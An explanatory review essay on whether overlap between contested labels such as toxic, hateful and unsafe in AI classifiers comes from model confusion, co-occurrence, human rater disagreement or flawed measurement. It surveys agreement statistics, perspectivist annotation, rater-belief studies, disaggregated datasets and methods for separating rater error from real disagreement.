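# Model confusion or human disagreement: judging how AI systems represent contested categories such as toxic, harmful and fair

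## What it means for a model to blur two contested categories

Platforms use language models to find toxic or hateful comments, and developers use them to check whether another model's answers are harmful or unfair. These categories are contested, meaning that competent people disagree about their boundaries for reasons that involve their values. The categories also overlap. Researchers often find that a model's scores for two of them move together, or that the model encodes both in nearly the same way. Sometimes this happens because the model cannot tell them apart, but the overlap may also come from the texts, the people who labelled them, or the way someone measured it.

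In an invented example, ten people read the comment "Everyone from Eastbrook is a thief, and you are an idiot for defending them" and answer yes or no to whether it is toxic and whether it is hateful. Nine say it is toxic, six of those nine also say it is hateful, and the tenth says it is neither. A model scores the comment 0.91 for toxic and 0.84 for hateful, and over thousands of other comments its two scores rise and fall together.

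Each of the ten is a rater, someone who assigns labels to texts (many papers use "annotator", and sometimes the rater is a model). Most datasets keep only an aggregated label, one answer per text, usually chosen by majority vote. Here most raters called the comment toxic and most called it hateful, so the dataset records it as both, just like a comment on which all ten agreed. A soft label instead records the share of raters who chose each label, here 0.9 for toxic and 0.6 for hateful. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing literature that trains models on soft labels because a single majority label can discard meaningful structure.

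Even soft labels don't show which raters chose which labels. If five of ten raters call a text toxic and five call it hateful, the same five people may have chosen both labels, or a different five may have chosen each. Only disaggregated labels, which record each rater's answers separately, can distinguish these cases. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists both soft and disaggregated labels as alternatives to discarding texts with low agreement.

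### Four causes of overlap

The least worrying reason for a model to blur two categories is co-occurrence, meaning that many texts belong to both. For some pairs this follows from the definitions. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, places hate speech inside both offensive and abusive language, so a model that scored a text as hateful and inoffensive would be making a mistake. Categories can overlap without any disagreement among raters. If a comment threatens every member of a religion, for example, all ten raters may call it both toxic and hateful. Raters can also disagree about a text that shows no overlap, such as a sarcastic remark about someone's cooking that splits them five to five on "toxic" while no one calls it hateful.

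Human disagreement, meaning the differences that remain when each rater has understood the task and judged with care, can also produce overlap. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) gave raters a definition of hate speech that covers attacks on a group over attributes "such as" race, religion or gender. Six of the ten raters think a home town counts as such an attribute, and four do not. If a model learns from many such people, its training data will label insults against towns, professions and football clubs hateful about half the time. The best the model can do is give these insults middling scores for hatefulness and high scores for toxicity, so the blur in its output reflects disagreement among people.

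A model confuses two categories when it treats them as alike, or swaps them, even though people reliably tell them apart. If all ten raters agree that a string of curses at a broken printer is rude but not hateful, and the model scores it high on both, the model has probably learned to use profanity as a cue for everything bad.

The remaining possibility is that the measure of overlap is at fault. Founta and colleagues let crowdworkers tick any of five kinds of inappropriate speech, and in one round collected around 20 judgments on most of 88 tweets. The cosine similarity between the votes for "abusive" and the votes for "hateful" was 0.62, which looks like considerable overlap, but the Pearson correlation between the same votes was 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity uses the raw vote counts, so it is high whenever both labels collect votes on most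 tweets. Pearson correlation first subtracts each label's average, so it is high only if the tweets with unusually many votes for one label also have unusually many for the other. For example, if four tweets get 5, 6, 5 and 6 votes for one label and 6, 5, 5 and 6 for the other, the cosine similarity is 0.99 and the correlation is 0.

Label names can mislead in the same way. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) notes that one dataset puts insults and humiliation under "offensive language", while several others put them under "hate speech". Training a model on both kinds of dataset gives it two labels for the same kind of insult. This is a good reason to ask what the field is "really classifying", as Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) do in the subtitle of *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*.

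Careless labels and real disagreement can both lead a model to blur two categories, and the two causes often occur together. *To Target or Not to Target* (2020) reports classifiers that confused abusive and hateful tweets, and attributes this partly to the training data. Raters also agreed least about "hateful": on average, 2.95 of five chose that label, compared with 3.53 for "abusive" and 3.90 for "normal". Some of the labels look like errors that a rater would correct on a careful second look. Raters labelled one tweet "hateful" for saying, with an expletive, that its writer was done with Twitter, but labelled a nearly identical tweet without the word "Twitter" "abusive". Neither tweet attacks a group of people. The classifiers' mistakes alone don't show how much of the confusion comes from careless labels and how much from a real dispute.

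Newer models also have trouble where people do. In the more reliable of the studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers, the average agreement between a language model and a human rater falls from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This drop is consistent with models reproducing human disagreement faithfully, but it does not rule out model confusion, since a text that is hard for people may be hard for a model for different reasons. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It reports that in content moderation, models grow less certain as raters disagree more, but the larger models are both more confident and further from the human labels than the smaller ones.

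### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

To say that raters disagree more about "hateful" than about "toxic", one needs a number. The simplest is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but raters who pay no attention will often agree by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

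The expected disagreement is the amount chance alone would produce, given how often the raters use each label. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's smallest example has two raters, Meg and Owen, who each answer yes or no for ten items. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Their 20 answers include 14 noes and 6 yeses. Two of those answers drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095. Agreement of 60 percent is hardly better than chance here, because with so many noes two people will often agree without looking at the items.

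Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for abusive language because abuse is rare. Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1 and 3 percent, depending on the label. Two raters who answered "no" to everything would therefore always agree with each other, and they would agree with a careful colleague on nearly every tweet.

Alpha works for any number of raters, for graded scales and for data with missing answers. It describes a whole set of texts, whereas a soft label describes a single text. Because alpha is calculated for one category at a time, it doesn't measure overlap between categories. Raters could reach an alpha of 1 on "toxic" and 1 on "hateful" while applying the two labels to exactly the same texts. A low alpha also doesn't show whether the raters were careless or honestly disagreed.

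### Overlap inside a model

Researchers can look for a blur in a language model's activations as well as in its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers, often thousands of them, that each layer produces when the model processes a comment. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. If it can identify toxic comments that weren't in its training data, the activations contain information about toxicity. A concept direction for "toxic" is a line in the same space along which toxic comments differ from the rest. Researchers often find it by subtracting the average activation of non-toxic comments from the average for toxic ones. The cosine of the angle between the directions for "toxic" and "hateful" is a measure of category overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they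 are at right angles.

All four causes can raise that number. For instance, if most of the toxic examples a researcher used were also hateful, the two directions will lie close together even if the model separates the categories well. There are few established methods for telling the causes apart. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works on disagreement among raters, lists interpretability that accounts for disagreement as an open problem.

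### How disagreement came to count as information

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) uses medical examples to challenge a long-held assumption among language-processing researchers that disagreement among raters is a sign of bad data. Aroyo and Welty asked crowdworkers which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. For a sentence that linked gadolinium agents to a fibrosis, some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two relations differ under their strict definitions, yet even most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty also note that one could argue that a cause includes a side effect, so the raters don't disagree at all.

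Aroyo and Welty traced disagreement to a poor worker, an unclear sentence or a pair of categories that ordinary language hardly separates, and they devised scores for each. They scored pairs of categories by relation similarity, the probability that a text with one label also carries the other. For the Eastbrook comment, the score is 1.0 in one direction, because every rater who said "hateful" also said "toxic", and 0.67 in the other, because six of the nine who said "toxic" also said "hateful". We would expect this asymmetry if hateful texts were a subset of toxic ones. Aroyo and Welty treat high similarity as a rough sign that two categories are easy to confuse, but when one category contains the other, the score can reach 1.0 without anyone being confused.

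They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because raters had to make choices they might not believe in. The spread of labels stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence, so the ten answers about Eastbrook give a fairly rough soft label. Another ten people could easily give 0.4 or 0.8 for "hateful".

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement is more than random scatter. They asked 50 raters to judge each pair of sentences, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If raters are all aiming at one true answer and missing it by varying amounts, their ratings should form a single hump. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single hump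 and a mixture of several to part of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ratings they had held back. For 20 percent of the pairs, they found a substantial second cluster. Most pairs showed consensus, but people who cite the study as evidence that disagreement is everywhere tend to omit this.

In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs, though longer texts also tire raters. The uncertainty of BERT, the language model tested, did not match the pattern of disagreement among people.

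A second cluster of ratings is good evidence that new raters will also split, but weaker evidence that both groups understood the task, because an unclear instruction read in two ways would also produce two clusters.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its current name and distinguished it from errors such as slips of attention. One of its examples is the question "Is this comment toxic?" Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. The term therefore also covers texts for which several labels are correct, where the categories co-occur and annotators need not disagree.

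In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Basile, Cabitza and colleagues argued for data perspectivism, which means collecting judgments from many raters and taking their differences seriously. In the weak form, researchers may then reduce the labels to one. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Basile and colleagues apply this beyond matters of taste, citing an agreement score of only 0.25 (on kappa, a relative of alpha) for the grading of ovarian cancer slides. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" in much the same way in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024). *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) instead defines weak perspectivism as the belief that a correct answer exists, and strong perspectivism as the belief that several valid answers coexist. The difference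 matters because a researcher can keep every label in training and still believe that one of them is right.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that variation should be preserved for its own sake. But Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and argue that, under the prevailing idea of "ground truth", researchers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

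### Why the cause matters

A platform might hide toxic comments and ban users who post hateful ones, and its engineers might find that the model's toxicity and hate scores are nearly interchangeable. If the cause is co-occurrence, they should leave the model alone, since training it to keep the scores apart would teach it to score hateful comments as not toxic. If the cause is model confusion, they need more training examples near the boundary, such as rude comments that every rater agrees are not hateful. Those examples will not help if the raters themselves are divided about insults to towns. Someone then has to decide whose view governs the bans, or the system has to report the disagreement. If the overlap comes from the formula or the choice of test comments, the engineers should fix those before they retrain anything. Xu and colleagues list better training, clearer guidelines and a better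 interface as remedies for rater error.

Founta and colleagues encouraged their raters to tick several labels where appropriate, then took much of the resulting overlap as a sign of confusion and merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one category. Agreement improved, and almost 70 percent of the tweets in the next round got the same label from at least four of five raters. The merger was sensible if the raters had been confused. But if they had meant that a tweet was both offensive and aggressive, the merger removed a distinction they could draw, and nobody can recover it from the labels that Founta and colleagues later collected for 80,000 tweets.

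## How people's labels differ, and which datasets record it

Two raters may label the same comment differently because of something in the comment, how researchers framed the question, or what each rater knows and believes. More context or a clearer definition may resolve the first two kinds of difference, but neither will remove a difference in values.

### Missing context, irony and reclaimed slurs

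Raters usually see a comment without the conversation around it, which Founta and colleagues point out can lead them to misread sarcasm. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) draws on interviews with researchers to list eight things that people weigh when they judge hate speech: the speaker, the target, the content, the context, the impact, the intention, the style and other cues. A comment on its own shows its content and style, and often its target, but raters have to guess the rest, and even careful raters can guess differently.

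*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives examples from a dataset in which raters answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether a post was offensive. Six raters split evenly between "no" and "yes" on an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news. Three raters answered "no" and two "yes" for a post that scolds men for calling their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". The two presumably answered "yes" because of the words it quotes. Another post, which two raters marked "no" and three "yes", opens with a reclaimed slur, a word that the group it targeted now uses among themselves. The text alone does not show whether the writer belongs to that group.

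Nobody chose "maybe" for any of these posts, which an average would hide: the joke gets the same mean score as a post that all six raters found borderline. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × (the smaller of the shares at the two ends of the scale) × (1 − the share in the middle)

The index is 1 for the joke and 0 for six answers of "maybe". They also trained models to predict the spread of a text's ratings from the text alone. The highest rank correlations with the actual spread were 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. Many posts have only four or five ratings, which makes the measured spread noisy, so these figures probably understate what the text contributes.

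Context gives raters more information but also more to interpret, and adding it can increase their disagreement as well as reduce it. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) showed raters a post alone and later showed it between an earlier comment and a reply, both written by GPT-4o. With the added context, raters from the group that the post was about and raters from outside it disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people, but more about posts on the other six groups in the study. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters also disagreed more when they saw longer passages.

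### Vague definitions and forced choices

Founta and colleagues showed their raters a definition of each label. They defined offensive language as profanity or "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" meant to insult someone, and abusive language as "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language" that uses profanity. Even a careful rater would have little basis for choosing between these two definitions. In the round with up to 20 judgments per tweet, votes for the two labels had a correlation of 0.32, the highest of any pair. Raters who chose different labels may still have agreed about the tweet.

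The answer format also affects the labels. In an earlier round, raters could tick several kinds of abuse, and votes for "abusive" and "hateful" were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. After the categories were merged, raters chose among abusive, hateful, normal and spam. On the same 300 tweets, the correlation fell to −0.38, presumably because voting for one label now usually meant not voting for the other. The broader meaning of "abusive" after the merger may also have contributed. Someone who saw only the later labels would conclude that people clearly distinguish the two categories.

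A scale with too many steps can also create differences between raters' labels. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) recount in *Rating the Raters* that the makers of one hate speech dataset offered five answers to a question about genocide, found that the answers did not work as an ordered scale, and reduced them to two. Before that change, two raters could choose different answers while holding much the same view.

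### Beliefs and identity

Nearly half of the raters in Founta and colleagues' large round came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States; the rest came from 112 other countries. They judged English-language tweets full of slang. When two raters disagree, the labels don't show whether they differ about what is hateful or about what the words mean.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then to answer questionnaires on seven attitudes. Five posts contained swear words, five used African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing.

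Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings for offensiveness (a correlation of −0.51) and racism (−0.57). Scores on that scale account for about a third of the variation in raters' average racism ratings. Raters who believed that hate speech does harm gave higher racism ratings (0.53), while those who valued the freedom to offend gave lower ones (−0.47), as did conservatives (−0.44). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters giving 3.59.

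Part of the largest correlation is almost guaranteed, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism in much the same terms. People who score high on the scale probably agree with that post, and people seldom call an opinion racist when they share it.

The links were weaker for other kinds of text. Traditional values correlated at 0.25 with finding swear words offensive. For posts in African American English, racist beliefs correlated with racism ratings at only 0.09, and Black and white raters did not differ reliably. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and answered a single question about each attitude. The main effects for prejudiced posts were in the same direction but modest. Conservatives also gave clearly higher racism ratings to posts with a reclaimed slur.

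Dataset makers can therefore reduce disagreement by hiring people who think alike, and Sap and colleagues note that some have selected crowdworkers for their liberal views. Annotators' beliefs may also carry over into models. On the prejudiced posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

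### Whether group membership predicts individual labels

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict an individual rater's labels. They trained a language model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters, with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they repeated this with randomly shuffled groups.

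Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding raters' demographic groups to a model did not significantly change its performance in any comparison. For women, the model's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. It was hard for the groups to improve the model because it had already learned from each rater's own labels, which are more informative than the rater's age. The study also considered only one attribute at a time.

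In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including ratings of offensiveness and chatbot safety, and gave it each rater's age, gender, race and education together. For raters whose other labels were in the training data, this information improved predictions somewhat, but an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID brought almost no further improvement. For new raters, the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone. The improvement for raters in the training data came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which effectively identified them.

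Zhang and Çöltekin reach the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). Their model combined six or more attributes per rater and predicted individual hate speech labels with an F1 score of 72.5, against 60.8 for a model with one output layer per rater. For toxicity, the scores were 64.5 and 54.3. They argue that the 2023 study found no improvement because most raters supply too few labels to train their own output layer.

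That criticism of the 2023 design is fair, but the new result doesn't overturn the 2025 one. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so practically every rater in the hate speech test set had also supplied training labels, and a combination of six attributes could again identify individual raters. About a third of the raters in the toxicity test set were new, but a model with one layer per rater is a weak baseline there because it is poorly suited to predicting raters absent from its training data. Zhang and Çöltekin also included political ideology, which both Orlikowski studies left out and which Sap and colleagues found to matter more than race. However, education separated raters in Zhang and Çöltekin's model at least as strongly as politics did.

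The toxicity scores in the 2023 and 2026 studies can't be compared, although both studies use the same source of ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The 2023 study counts ratings of 2 and above as toxic, while the 2026 study counts anything above 0. The lower threshold should produce more toxic labels, but the share labeled toxic falls from 70 percent in the 2023 study to 43 percent in the 2026 study, so the samples or the coding must differ in some other way too.

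Current evidence suggests that a person's age, gender, race and education are weak predictors of how they will label a particular comment. Their beliefs about the subject and their previous labels are both better predictors.

### Three datasets that keep every rater's answers

Answering questions like these requires data that keep each person's answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers chatbot safety. ModelCitizens compares raters inside and outside a targeted group. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

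| Dataset | Texts | Ratings per text | What raters judged | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 16 safety questions: yes, no or unsure | 123, United States |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 60–70 | 24 safety questions: yes, no or unsure | 173, United States and India |
| ModelCitizens | 6,822 posts | 6, half from the targeted group | Toxicity to that group, from 1 to 5 | 828, United States |
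| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments | About 4, but over 200 for 70 reference comments | Ten graded questions | 11,143, United States |

A soft label is more reliable when it is based on more ratings. If half of all possible raters would call a text unsafe, the share who do so in a random sample of n raters typically differs from half by √(0.25 ÷ n). That is about 5 percentage points with 104 raters, 20 with six and 25 with four. Only DICES and the 70 reference comments have enough ratings per text to show with any precision how people divide over a single one.

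In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the last reply for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers with language models, reproduces the overall question from DICES-990, which asks whether the reply seems unsafe "for any reason". One of the replies only tells a user that they don't have to talk if they don't want to.

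In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues count a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the 16 questions. About a third of the verdicts are unsafe by this rule. The rule can conceal disagreement, because two raters may both give an "unsafe" verdict when one objected to bias and the other to misinformation. It also magnifies mistakes, since a rater who wrongly answers yes to one question in a hundred would mark about 15 percent of harmless conversations as unsafe.

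Safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A majority vote will call a reply safe even if 40 percent of raters see harm in it. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences from noise. The conversations are also few and deliberately provocative, so we can learn little from them about ordinary use.

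ModelCitizens records toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the group each post targets. Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups from an existing dataset and added 4,302 versions with context. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders gave higher ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

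Chance accounts for some of the 27.5 percent, because each side has only three raters per post. If 30 percent of people in both groups would call a post toxic, three random raters from each group would still reach opposite majorities about a third of the time. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence that the groups really differ. But Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions rather than reporting what they themselves find toxic. The statements and contexts are also synthetic, so the rates may not hold for real posts.

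The Measuring Hate Speech corpus breaks hatefulness into ten questions, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanization and violence. Each rater labelled 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, which links all the raters together. Kennedy and colleagues could then estimate how readily each person calls things hateful. Their model is:

log(pₖ ÷ pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the height of the step between the two answers. A rater with a high α is slower to call something hateful, so the name "severity" is confusing.

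On a yes-or-no question with δ and τ at 0, a rater with severity 0 answers yes about a comment with θ at 1 with probability 0.73, and a rater with severity 2 does so with probability 0.27. The two will often disagree, although each applies a stable standard. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters need to be consistent with themselves more than with one another, and their estimates distinguish strict raters from lenient ones with a reliability of 94 percent.

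One severity value can't describe a rater who is strict about insults to one religion and lax about insults to another. Kennedy and colleagues also used the measurement model's fit statistics to help remove poor raters, which risks discarding people whose views are sincere but unusual. The corpus is still useful for comparing language models with people. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the ten questions to nine language models, the models applied a much higher threshold than people did for dehumanization, violence and genocide.

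### Overlap in the labels themselves

Human labels overlap before any model learns from them. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, answers to all ten questions are positively correlated, from 0.31 for the least related pair to 0.93 for violence and genocide. The correlation between insult and disrespect is 0.89. Much of this overlap occurs because one comment often fits several categories, as a call for genocide is also a call for violence. The choice of comments probably raises the correlations further. Kennedy and colleagues chose many comments that were likely to be very hateful or supportive and few that were neutral, and extreme comments tend to score high or low on every question.

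Datasets from the late 2010s are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how inconsistently labels were used. Fortuna and colleagues compared labels across datasets by averaging word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word meanings, for each label. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, "hate speech" in a 2017 Twitter dataset was very different from "hate speech" in a 2016 one, but fairly close to "identity hate" in a collection of Wikipedia comments. Because the method compares vocabulary, some of the distance may reflect different topics rather than different definitions. The review also reports that some classifiers lost more than 30 points of F1 when researchers moved them between Twitter hate speech datasets.

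Definitions also differ on whether abuse needs a human target. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* does not count attacks on beliefs, countries and ideologies as abuse, since they may be legitimate criticism, but an earlier scheme does. Two raters who follow different schemes could label "that religion is idiotic" differently without misreading it or holding different values.

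The low agreement about "hateful" in the Founta tweets partly reflects carelessness, but *To Target or Not to Target* also quotes two tweets whose labels differ for a plausible reason. Raters labelled "some women need to grow the hell up" hateful, and a similar complaint about "some people" abusive. The first tweet names a group covered by the definition of hate speech. Raters who understand that definition can still disagree about whether a jibe at some women is an attack on women.

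## Separating rater error from real disagreement

A dataset stores a careless label and a considered one in the same way. If raters split three to two on whether a jibe at "some women" is hateful, and a model gives it a middling score, the model may have reproduced a real dispute or only two people's mistakes. To find out which, researchers have to identify the labels that raters would withdraw after a careful second look. They can't treat every unusual label as a mistake, because that would remove the disagreement they want to study.

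### Asking the same rater again

One check is to show raters some texts a second time, after they have probably forgotten their first answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023), by Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, proposed this test-retest check as a way to separate the causes of label variation, and is cited in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023). Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran applied the check to hate speech in 2023 to study how time and working in a second language affect raters' consistency, work cited in *Hate Personified* (2024).

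Checking whether each rater gives the same answer twice suits contested categories because it doesn't require raters to agree with one another. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses the example of asking people for their favorite ice cream flavor. People aren't expected to share a favorite, but each person should name the same flavor when asked again.

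Test-retest results also give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is real. Suppose that raters contradict themselves on 10 percent of repeated yes-or-no questions, and that any two raters disagree with each other on 30 percent of texts. If the contradictions are random slips, two raters with identical views would still disagree on 10 percent of texts. Let d be the share of texts on which two raters' settled views differ. Then:

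0.30 = 0.9 × d + 0.1 × (1 − d)

The first term covers texts on which the raters' views and labels both differ. The second covers texts on which their views match but one rater makes a labeling error. Solving for d gives 0.25, so most of the disagreement in this example is real.

Figures on rater consistency are scarce. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labelled toxic texts, and on average they gave similar texts similar labels 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the labelling scheme. The paper acknowledges that five people are too few for statistical conclusions. Because the texts were similar but not identical, some of the differences in labels may also have been justified.

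Consistency can also mislead. A rater who misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again and look reliable. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it without thinking. But a careful rater may give two different answers because the text is hard or both answers seem acceptable.

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a task of this hard kind, in which raters chose a word such as "because" or "whereas" to connect two sentences. A model that had learned each rater's habits predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 75 when there were five categories, but only 23 when there were 17. More categories make the task harder for any model, and the score of a model that ignored the raters' identities also fell, from 35 to 17. But Yung and colleagues trace part of the problem to the raters,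 who were inconsistent on cases that demanded a lot of thought, so their disagreement on those cases was neither just carelessness nor a stable difference in perspective.

### Asking raters to defend their labels

Repeating a question can show that a label is unstable, but not why. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore also asked raters for reasons. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence was true, false or undetermined, given the first. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explained labels.

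At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations for each pair of sentences, including their own, with no names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "undetermined" because the first sentence gives no upper limit, and both later stood by that label. A third chose "true" but later withdrew it. The fourth chose "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, and later withdrew that too, although two of the other raters thought the explanation made sense. Only "undetermined" remains valid if raters judge their own labels, but "false"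 does too if their peers judge them.

In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, raters stood by 89 percent of their explained labels. Of the 878 distinct labels given to the sentence pairs, 129 (about 15 percent) were errors in the judgment of the raters who gave them. When the researchers removed the explained labels that raters rejected as their own mistakes, agreement rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50. When they instead kept only the explained labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted, it rose to 0.69.

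The first rise is better evidence than the second that some of the apparent disagreement was error. The second came from removing labels that other people rejected, which is almost bound to increase agreement. Even after raters had withdrawn their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so considerable variation remained. The 15 percent is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary data, because the sentence pairs came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed.

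The method assumes that a withdrawn label was a mistake. But raters saw everyone's explanations before they judged their own, so some may have withdrawn a sincere view because they read a better argument or noticed that nobody else shared it. Standing by a label does not prove that it is sound, either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that raters can agree while all misinterpreting the concept in the same way. Drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten members of annotation teams, the paper lists ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity alongside error as separate sources of trouble. These can look alike in the labels but need different remedies.

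It's also unclear how well the second round would work for toxicity. Consider the explanation "this is hateful because it attacks people for where they come from". A rater who doesn't think attacks over home towns count as hate speech might accept this explanation as coherent, or might reject it because they disagree. Asking whether it "makes sense" doesn't tell them which to do. If raters reject explanations because of their own values, peer judging would discard minority views as errors.

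### When a rater would accept either answer

So far, each rater has been either right or wrong about their own opinion. Many raters, however, would accept more than one answer, and a form that allows only one forces them to choose. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this with a model of how labels come about:

O = F(Eθ)

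Here θ is the share of raters who hold each stable response set, meaning the answers a rater would consistently accept after careful thought. E is a table of probabilities for errors, such as overlooking an answer that the rater would accept on reflection. F is a table of probabilities for how raters pick a single answer from the set they have in mind. O is the share of each answer in the finished dataset, which is usually all that researchers see.

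Suppose that 30 percent of raters accept only "toxic" for some comment, 30 percent accept only "not toxic", and 40 percent accept both. Nobody makes an error. The result then depends entirely on what the last group does when the form makes them choose:

| Answers the rater accepts | Share of raters | Say "toxic" if the last group picks it 80% of the time | Say "toxic" if the last group picks it 20% of the time |
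|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only "not toxic" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 32% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 62% | 38% |

The majority flips from "toxic" to "not toxic" although nobody has changed their opinion. A small change in the instructions, such as "if in doubt, choose toxic", might be enough to cause this. Test-retest consistency could also be low, since people who accept both answers may pick a different one next time, and a researcher could easily mistake that for carelessness.

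Raters can make errors before they are forced to choose one answer. Suppose 30 percent of raters accept only "toxic", 30 percent accept only "not toxic", and 40 percent accept both. If a quarter of those who accept both overlook "not toxic", the groups appear to be 40, 30 and 30 percent. If the raters who still see both answers as acceptable pick "toxic" 20 percent of the time, 46 percent of all raters say "toxic" instead of 38 percent.

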